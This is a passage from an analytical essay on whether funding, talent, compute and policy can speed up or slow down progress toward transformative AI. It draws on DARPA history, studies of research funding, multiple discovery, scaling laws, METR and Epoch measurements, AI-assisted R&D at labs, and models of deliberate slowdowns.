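The money was not all wasted. DARPA's support helped establish parallel computing, in which many processors share a task, and modern AI depends on it. One planning system reportedly saved the military more during the Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost. *ARPA and SCI* argues that an agency of DARPA's size can exploit technologies that are nearly ready but can seldom make other technologies ready. Neural networks were not nearly ready. Roland and Shiman mention that a revival of interest in brain-like computing influenced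 the initiative in the late 1980s but faded before the initiative ended. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, later said that the computers of the time had been thousands of times too slow and the datasets thousands of times too small.

But Strategic Computing was far too small to be a good test of what a crash programme could have done. In 1988, 0.4 percent of American GDP was about $21 billion, roughly 200 times what DARPA was spending on the programme. With that much money, it might have backed neural networks as well as expert systems and produced faster computers some years earlier. But it is hard to believe that it could have made computers thousands of times faster by 1993.

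### The funding test in 2026

Levin and Maas argued that AI had not reached a runway in 2020. They pointed out that no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion a year. These companies would presumably have spent far more on AGI if anyone could have made a convincing case that it was within sprinting distance.

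AI laboratories have since passed this test many times over. OpenAI alone announced $40 billion of new funding in March 2025. The 1 percent of GDP that Patel had come to regard as normal is two and a half times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Levin and Maas had wrongly expected spending on this scale to be beyond the private sector.

The spending shows that well-informed people believe they can put enormous sums to use. It is weaker evidence that they are right about AGI, because much of the money pays for computers that serve today's customers, and a company could earn it back without building AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that spending like this had a 90 percent chance of occurring if the field were on a runway and a 50 percent chance if it were not. Someone who initially put the probability of a runway at 50 percent should then raise it to 64 percent. The lack of money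 in 2020 was probably stronger evidence against a runway than today's spending is for one.

High spending also limits how much more a government could add. Ten times the present level would be about 10 percent of American GDP, and a hundred times would be all of it. A state can therefore hardly attempt the sprint that Levin and Maas imagined any longer, suddenly outspending everyone by a factor of ten or more. If there is a runway, private companies are already far along it. A government might still speed up progress by pooling the companies' computers or hastening the construction of power plants, but this would perhaps only double or triple the effort.

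### Directed and undirected research

A funder who wants to get a field onto a runway could pay for research aimed at a particular use, or pay scientists to follow their curiosity. In the 1960s, two parts of the US government investigated which kind of research had led to useful inventions, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) studied 20 recent weapons and other military systems. Its teams identified what made each one better than its predecessor and traced those improvements to 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. In 61 percent of the events, the researchers had a specific system in mind. More than 85 percent of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. The teams traced only 0.3 percent of events, about two, to undirected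 science.

Early results from Hindsight worried supporters of basic research, and the National Science Foundation responded with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES examined five innovations: the oral contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials used in computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. All five originated in research with no practical mission. About 70 percent of the events that led to them were research of this kind, most often done 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of the magnetic materials, for example, starts with work on crystals in 1895.

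In *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, Pirtle and Moore (2019) attribute the disagreement largely to how each team designed its study. Hindsight went back only about 20 years, but TRACES found that 70 percent of the undirected research had happened before that. Hindsight also examined upgrades to existing weapons, whereas TRACES examined new inventions. The teams classified research differently, and each team's findings suited its sponsor. A draft of Hindsight called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", but after other agencies objected, the Pentagon changed the passage to say that research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

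The longer period does not show that TRACES was right. Pirtle and Moore point out that Hindsight's events became rarer towards the edge of its 20-year window, which would be unexpected if much relevant work lay just beyond it. But Hindsight counted every event equally, and Pirtle and Moore note that one of its few events from basic science was the transistor. If a few events account for most progress, a simple count can give almost no weight to the ones that matter most.

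Both results make sense if undirected research helps to produce the knowledge that directed research then builds on. In *The Science Before the War*, Mills and Mills (2020) accept that a huge government effort produced the atomic bomb, but argue that such efforts need a supply of basic, undirected science. A study of medical research funding in three countries, co-led by RAND Europe, found a similar division. Clinical research did more for patients over 15 to 20 years, while basic research was better for building knowledge over longer periods (summarised in RAND, *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded*, 2011).

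The best choice for AI therefore depends partly on when the funder expects transformative AI to arrive. In Project Hindsight, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. At that pace, undirected research that starts in 2026 would come too late to affect an arrival in the early 2030s, but it could matter a great deal for one in 2060. Ideas in AI can reach products faster than this. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT, which relies on it, appeared five years later.

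### When several people find the same thing

Money pays for researchers, but how much they speed up a discovery depends on when it would have happened without them. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought that such discoveries become more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge. If a rival would have made the same discovery three months later, the discoverer's work made it happen three months sooner.

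The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that even discoveries made by one scientist would often have been made by others, who gave up when they saw the result in print. Merton still thought great scientists mattered. Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 discoveries with others, and it took 30 other scientists, many of them famous, to make them. Someone else could make any one of these discoveries, but it would have been much harder to replace Kelvin for all of them.

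Duplicate discoveries could occur by chance, so they do not prove that a discovery was inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this explanation from the late 1970s, building on work by the historian Derek de Solla Price. Suppose many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery, so the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. The next table compares this distribution, with an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton studied.

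| Independent discoverers | Merton's count | Count expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The fit is good except in the last row, which has more cases than predicted, probably because some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, 37 percent of possible discoveries would have no discoverer in the period. A scientist who made a discovery would have a 37 percent chance of being the only one to make it. If the average were three, that chance would fall to 5 percent. The number of capable people working on the same problem therefore matters more than whether the discovery is inherently inevitable.

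Near-simultaneous discoveries may be further apart than people imagine. Only about a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, and about a third spanned ten years or more. A ten-year delay would be enormous for AI.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent test. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model about ten weeks later, and Google released one in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a stronger model, R1, and explained how it had trained it. These dates suggest that reasoning models would have arrived within months even without OpenAI. The discoveries were not fully independent, because rivals could see from o1 that the approach worked and may have put more people on it as a result. But DeepSeek was already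 working on a relevant method. It had described a way to train models on mathematics by trial and error in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared.

The history of backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, shows that a discovery can also come too early to matter. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks later that decade. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, but neural networks did not become the dominant approach in AI for another quarter of a century, largely because they lacked the faster computers and bigger datasets that Hinton described. If Linnainmaa had never published, the deep-learning boom would probably have started at about the same time.

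### What a star researcher is worth

AI companies pay their best researchers as if they were hard to replace. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer *The New York Times* reported that Meta had agreed to pay a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

Such offers can make sense for a company competing with rivals even if the researcher hardly affects when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on compute, and a new recruit finds a way to make it 1 percent more productive. If rivals would need six months to find the same improvement, the company has gained the equivalent of $250 million. But if the whole field advanced 1 percent faster for those six months, it would end up less than two days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The company also keeps the recruit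 away from its competitors and may learn something about their methods.

High pay is still some evidence that talent is scarce. If the leading companies thought any of a thousand people could do the job equally well, they would not bid this much for one of them. A few researchers may be unusually good at judging which experiments should get a large share of a company's computers. Choosing the wrong experiments could delay a company by months, and if all the leading companies made the same mistake, it would delay the whole field.

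A single person is likely to have the most influence on problems that few others are working on. Levin and Maas note that a problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical advances by the field's best thinkers, and that adding many ordinary researchers probably won't help. If transformative AI depends on an idea like the one Byrnes describes, the researcher who could bring it years closer may be working on toy models for an ordinary salary, and the companies bidding for star researchers may not know whom to hire.

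## How closely AI progress has followed its inputs

One sign of a runway, according to Levin and Maas, is that researchers know how performance depends on inputs. AI researchers have known this since 2020 for one measure of performance, pretraining loss.

### Scaling laws and the supply of ideas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added compute, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula is

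loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is a floor that no model of this kind can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of the model they built to test the formula, loss is about 1.94. If developers divide extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the gap between loss and the floor. Loss then falls to 1.86, and another tenfold increase takes it to 1.81.

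A scaling law of this kind applies to a fixed method, but researchers keep finding better methods. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation for the supply of new ideas, which owes most to Charles Jones. For AI it can be written as

*g* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of current methods, *g* is its yearly growth rate, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. As in Li and colleagues' model, the exponent λ is the elasticity of progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying *A* by the compute in a training run gives effective compute, which determines capability on this account.

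If β is above zero, progress keeps slowing when effort stays constant. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had come to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Steady progress in a field is therefore usually a sign that effort is growing.

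Under the equation, a single increase in spending also has a limited effect. If λ and β were equal and the whole field permanently doubled its research effort relative to its previous path, methods would eventually be twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but they would not keep improving faster than before. In a field whose efficiency triples every year, a doubling equals a lead of about seven and a half months.

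AI research uses both people and compute for experiments. A company that is short of chips can hire more researchers instead if people can replace compute, but if each needs the other, the extra researchers mostly wait for computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily one replaces the other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI companies. They found that people and compute replace each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest AI models. Which result is right matters a great deal if AI systems become the researchers, because they could greatly increase the supply of labour without adding chips.

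### When success attracts money

Scaling laws come from controlled experiments in which researchers vary the compute and keep the method the same. Nobody can run such an experiment on the whole industry. Since about 2020, spending, staff, compute and capability have all risen together, and capability has partly caused the spending. According to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate. Revenue helps pay for chips, so better models also lead to more compute.

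Even without this feedback, the causes would be hard to separate. Suppose an index of capability rises by ten points a year while compute grows fourfold a year. One economist may credit compute with all ten points, while another may think that five come from ideas that would have arrived anyway. Both explanations fit the record, but if compute stopped growing, the first economist would expect progress to stop and the second would expect five points a year. More years of the same steady growth would not settle the disagreement. The economists would need a change in compute unrelated to AI's success, such as a drop caused by a war or an earthquake that closed chip factories.

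Delays between spending and results add to the problem. A company may order a data centre in 2024, finish it in 2026 and see the benefit in a model months later. If its spending rises quickly in the meantime, anyone who compares this year's spending with this year's progress will attribute the progress to the wrong spending.

### Task length and compute

METR's time horizon is one of the longest records of AI capability. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months, which is roughly 3.3-fold growth a year.

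In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker noted that training compute had also grown steadily over this period, by a factor of three to four a year according to a later post, *METR Time Horizons*. They assumed that the time horizon rises as a power of effective compute, and that spending on compute also pays for the experiments that produce better methods. From these assumptions and the two steady trends, they derived that the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

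They then applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, in which growth slows later in the decade. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued. On this model, anyone who can change how fast compute grows has a great deal of control over the timeline.

Most of that control comes from the assumptions, however. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that AI systems cannot improve AI methods without more compute, and two steady trends cannot show whether they were right. They described their own experimental evidence as limited.

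Later data don't fit the rule well. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every three and a half months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Compute did not grow any faster than before. If compute alone set the pace, its growth would have had to rise from three- to fourfold a year to nine- to sixteenfold.

The measurements are rough, but measurement error probably doesn't explain the faster growth. After METR (2026) revised its tasks, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had a measured human time, and most of the others relied on estimates. But an error that large in one model's time horizon equals only about four months of progress at the recent rate, and the faster growth lasted about two years.

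### What better methods contribute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which means efficiency rose a little under threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many tests on a single scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train this year will take fewer than 2 × 10^25 next year.

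Some estimates are far higher. Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall by a factor of 60 in a year. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the output of the leader's model. So Scher's figure may be right for followers but greatly overstate how fast better methods advance the frontier.

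If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add a further threefold gain, those methods account for 44 percent of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their share rises to 56 percent with a sixfold gain and 75 percent with a sixtyfold gain. Limiting the size of training runs would give more control over AI progress if the share is at the low end.

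Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If leading developers had increased their models' training compute fourfold every year since then, they would have passed 10^27 operations by the spring of 2026, more than ten times what Anthropic used for those frontier models.

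This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the deliberate-process view, in which larger training runs account for nearly all progress. It is much weaker evidence that progress depends on luck, because developers can also spend money to find better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can spend far more on thousands of experiments than on the final training run. This spending is part of *R* in the equation for ideas, but a count of operations in the final run excludes it.

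### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90 percent faster over about two years from April 2024 than over the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI noted that both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

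The break comes slightly early for this explanation, since OpenAI released o1-preview only in September 2024. But Epoch AI found the break by fitting straight lines to scattered points, so its date could easily be off by a few months. The agreement between the two measures is also less reassuring than it seems, because both rely largely on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

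In a later analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, progress accelerated most where developers had directed their effort.

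Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 to get a better model mainly through larger-scale pretraining, and it gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved at almost the same loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

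The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 seems to have come much more from a new idea than from more compute. More compute does seem to explain the improvement from o1 to o3. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that it had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude and that performance had kept improving. The new method had given developers another way to spend money on progress, and the returns to spending then became fairly predictable again.

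The acceleration could also be partly temporary. Early reinforcement learning used a small share of a developer's training compute, so the amount it used could grow much faster than the total. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases would make the two equal. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute, unless the developer cut pretraining. A forecaster who extrapolated from the years of faster growth would then overestimate later progress.

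### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss runs from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026. On the company's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing important mathematical results. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model with a loss of 0.76.

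Pretraining loss did not fall steadily. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years, but apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before.

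The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, the model has to predict more text per token, so its loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the curve would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but would not by itself explain the steep fall two years later.

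Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only a partial check on whether any company with enough money would get the same result, because Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI for years. It is better evidence that the measure is usable.

It is also unclear how much effective compute the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 represents, because nobody knows the floor for this text. If Hoffmann and colleagues' curve applies, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30 percent of the gap between the loss and the floor. The fall would then take about 20 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 270 times if it is 0.65. A government can't work out how much of any input a developer needed from a smooth record of loss alone.

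OpenAI attributes the faster fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If that is right, the break came largely from the company's earlier decisions and would surprise outsiders but not the people who funded the work. OpenAI adds that AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### Abilities that nobody foresaw

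Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote its post on loss, lists the abilities that appeared as loss fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared when loss fell below 0.8.

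OpenAI could track its models' loss as it fell, but it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Its researchers had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When they switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving, one after another, problems that some of them had long thought about. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

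A small improvement in average performance can produce a sudden new ability if a task has many steps that must all be right. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish fewer than 1 percent of such proofs. At 99 percent per step it will finish 37 percent, and at 99.5 percent it will finish 61 percent. Loss is averaged over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with hard proofs, so a model can go from 95 to 99.5 percent per step while its loss hardly changes. Yudkowsky's example of uranium bricks is similar, in that a small addition to the pile can start a chain reaction, but nobody knows where the equivalent threshold is for AI.

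In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of strict scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. With more gradual scoring, the same models improved smoothly. This suggests that developers could foresee more abilities if they measured partial success. But partial credit is of limited use for an open problem, because nobody can tell how close a failed attempt came without knowing the solution.

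It is also uncertain whether loss caused the mathematical results. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but notes that everything about the models was improving over the same period. With o1 and o3, abilities rose much higher while loss did not change. The 0.76 model may have needed both stronger pretraining and better reinforcement learning, in which case another developer could reach the same loss without getting the same mathematical results.

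A developer can therefore choose its budget and, roughly, its model's loss, but it has much less control over which abilities the model gains. This randomness differs from that of Byrnes's missing algorithm because the surprises come from continued spending, and they would presumably become much rarer if spending stopped.

### AI as an input to its own development

AI systems now do part of the research that the growth equation counts as effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled (Kwa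 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. The condition about quality is also hard to check, since AI systems can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

A better test is whether the models improve faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on its capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of that earlier period falls after the break Epoch AI found, so the estimate mainly compares the new pace with the pace after that break.

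This result surprised people, including many at METR. The growth equation shows why: if ideas get harder to find, effort must keep growing just to hold the pace steady, and doubling the pace requires a very large increase in some input. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

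As a rough check, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI's 80 percent share of the increase is about 0.7, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.6. With λ at 0.5, the value Gan assumed, this would require 2.6 times the research effort, which fits Kwa's estimate fairly well but the staff's own impressions badly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, λ would have to be only about 0.2, perhaps because extra labour is of little use without more compute for experiments. They probably overestimated, though, and METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

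METR's main estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability, perhaps because the company tuned them less to benchmarks. If so, some of the apparent acceleration is only Anthropic catching up with its rivals on the tests. METR also warns that the index covers well-specified tasks, and that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. But it saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently.

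Outsiders can't weigh most of this for themselves because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, at least some of the speedup comes from knowledge that competitors could copy, since a speedup that came only from having an unusually large number of chips would not need the same secrecy.

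In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

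Both companies may be right about themselves, since they use different indices and could differ in how well they use AI for research. If the true acceleration across the industry is nearer METR's 1.4 than 1.9, a steady trend at one company and a doubling at another would not be very surprising. There is other evidence that AI improves faster on tests than in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on the length of the tasks its models complete at work with 80 percent success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, so slow progress on ordinary, messy work may be more relevant than fast progress on tests.

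AI's growing role in research makes it harder to learn from past data how much inputs contribute to progress. Success used to attract inputs mainly through investors and customers, which took months or years. Now a better model adds to research effort as soon as a company's staff start using it. When capability and effort rise together, part of the rise in effort is a result of capability, so a simple comparison will overstate how much effort contributes to progress. But running thousands of AI researchers takes compute, which costs money, so a company can control research effort by deciding how much compute to give them. It lacked this means of control when its only choice was whom to hire.

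### Which view fits which part of the record

The deliberate-process view fits the evidence best when developers already know the method. It explains the scaling laws, the matching growth of task length and compute before 2024, and the gain from o1 to o3. It can also explain most of OpenAI's fall in loss in 2026, if the company is right about the cause. In these cases people chose an input and got roughly the result they expected, sometimes years later.

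Growth in inputs explains reasoning models less well. No scaling law for pretraining predicted that a model could gain 15 points without any fall in loss. Someone had to find the method, and the pace of the whole field then changed. This is weak evidence that nobody can control when transformative AI arrives, since several companies were working on similar methods and DeepSeek previewed its version within about ten weeks. The unforeseen abilities are stronger evidence for that view. If transformative AI depends on an ability that appears at some unknown level of loss, developers could control how fast they reduce loss and still be unable to say when they would reach that level.

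This evidence leaves Byrnes's version of that view largely untested, because every trend from 2022 to 2026 measures language models and systems built on them. The success of these models in mathematics should make people less confident that they lack something essential, but he could reply that solving problems is different from founding and running a company for years. If an algorithm is missing, the loss curve would not show it until somebody found that algorithm.

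The evidence is weakest on how large cuts in inputs would affect progress. Compute for frontier AI has grown every year since 2020, and no leading developer has gone through several years with a much smaller budget. Almost all the evidence that progress follows inputs therefore comes from years when inputs were rising. If companies lost half their compute, their progress might slow by half. It might slow by much less if they dropped their least useful experiments first, or by more if both staff and AI systems were left waiting for chips.

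## Whether developers and governments can slow progress

The closest thing to a test of large cuts in AI research came in 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped some of its training and several company leaders called for limits on the whole industry. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, he was urging every leading developer to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

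### The claim that advanced AI is inevitable

People who call advanced AI inevitable usually rely on three premises. The first is that many companies and countries could build it, so if one stops, another will carry on. The second is that the rewards are so large that somebody will always want to build it. The third is that the necessary knowledge spreads, so nobody can keep it from others for long.

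Amodei's January essay contained all three. He thought powerful AI was so simple to create that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, and that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting rewards of trillions of dollars a year and calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain.

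Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that somebody will build transformative AI eventually, not when. If the leading developers stopped and others needed five more years to reach the same point, transformative AI would still arrive, but five years later. Vinge's version has the same gap, since a country that outlaws a technology may let someone else get it first, but perhaps much later than that country would have.

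Katja Grace, who studied sudden jumps in technology for AI Impacts, argued against this view more directly in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She listed valuable technologies that people have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of people and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about half a million people a year worldwide. Countries have mostly avoided human genetic enhancement without needing a treaty, even though it might make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

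The list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but weaker evidence about AI. Few of these technologies offered a company large revenues within a year or two, and cloning has little military use. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, and restraint there has been partial. Nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. A list of restrained technologies also leaves out failed attempts at restraint, a selection problem that a sceptic could also find in Levin and Maas's list of megaprojects.

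Grace also questioned the rewards of winning. If the winner is likely to lose control of the AI, winning is not worth much, and a government that believes this has little reason to race. The strength of the premise therefore depends on what the competitors believe about the danger, and they can change their minds, as Amodei did about slowing down.

The premise that there are many actors is also weak, at least at the frontier. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's newsletter commentary on Amodei's proposal, describes two American companies as dominating progress there. Joining them requires very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. But if the leaders slowed down, rivals who are now months behind would catch up, and there would be more actors at the frontier.

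In 1939, before the Second World War began, Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission to keep the knowledge from spreading. The researchers were scattered across several countries, and the attempt failed when one group, in Paris, published its results anyway. From 1940 American scientists withheld their papers, with considerable success.

The spread of knowledge can also give a leader some control over how fast those behind it progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer left to copy as the gap closes. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. For both to hold, the follower must at first get 81 percent of its progress from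 the leader, a share nobody has measured. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

### Cutting research while compute grows

A laboratory that wants to slow down can use less of its compute for research and more for serving customers. Gan used the model described earlier to calculate how much this delays the point at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

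In that model, the pace of progress equals the productivity of research times the square root of research compute. Productivity depends only on how capable AI already is. To get from the start to the finish, a laboratory therefore has to accumulate a fixed total, adding up the square root of its research compute month by month. A smaller research share makes the total accumulate more slowly. But the laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, so the square root doubles every year. If research gets *x* percent of compute throughout, the period lasts

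*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*)) months

The 1.83 makes *T* equal 18 months at a research share of 50 percent, which Gan treats as full speed.

| Share of compute for research | Length of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 18.0 months | none |
| 25 percent | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 5 percent | 33.1 months | 15.1 months |
| 1 percent | 45.6 months | 27.6 months |

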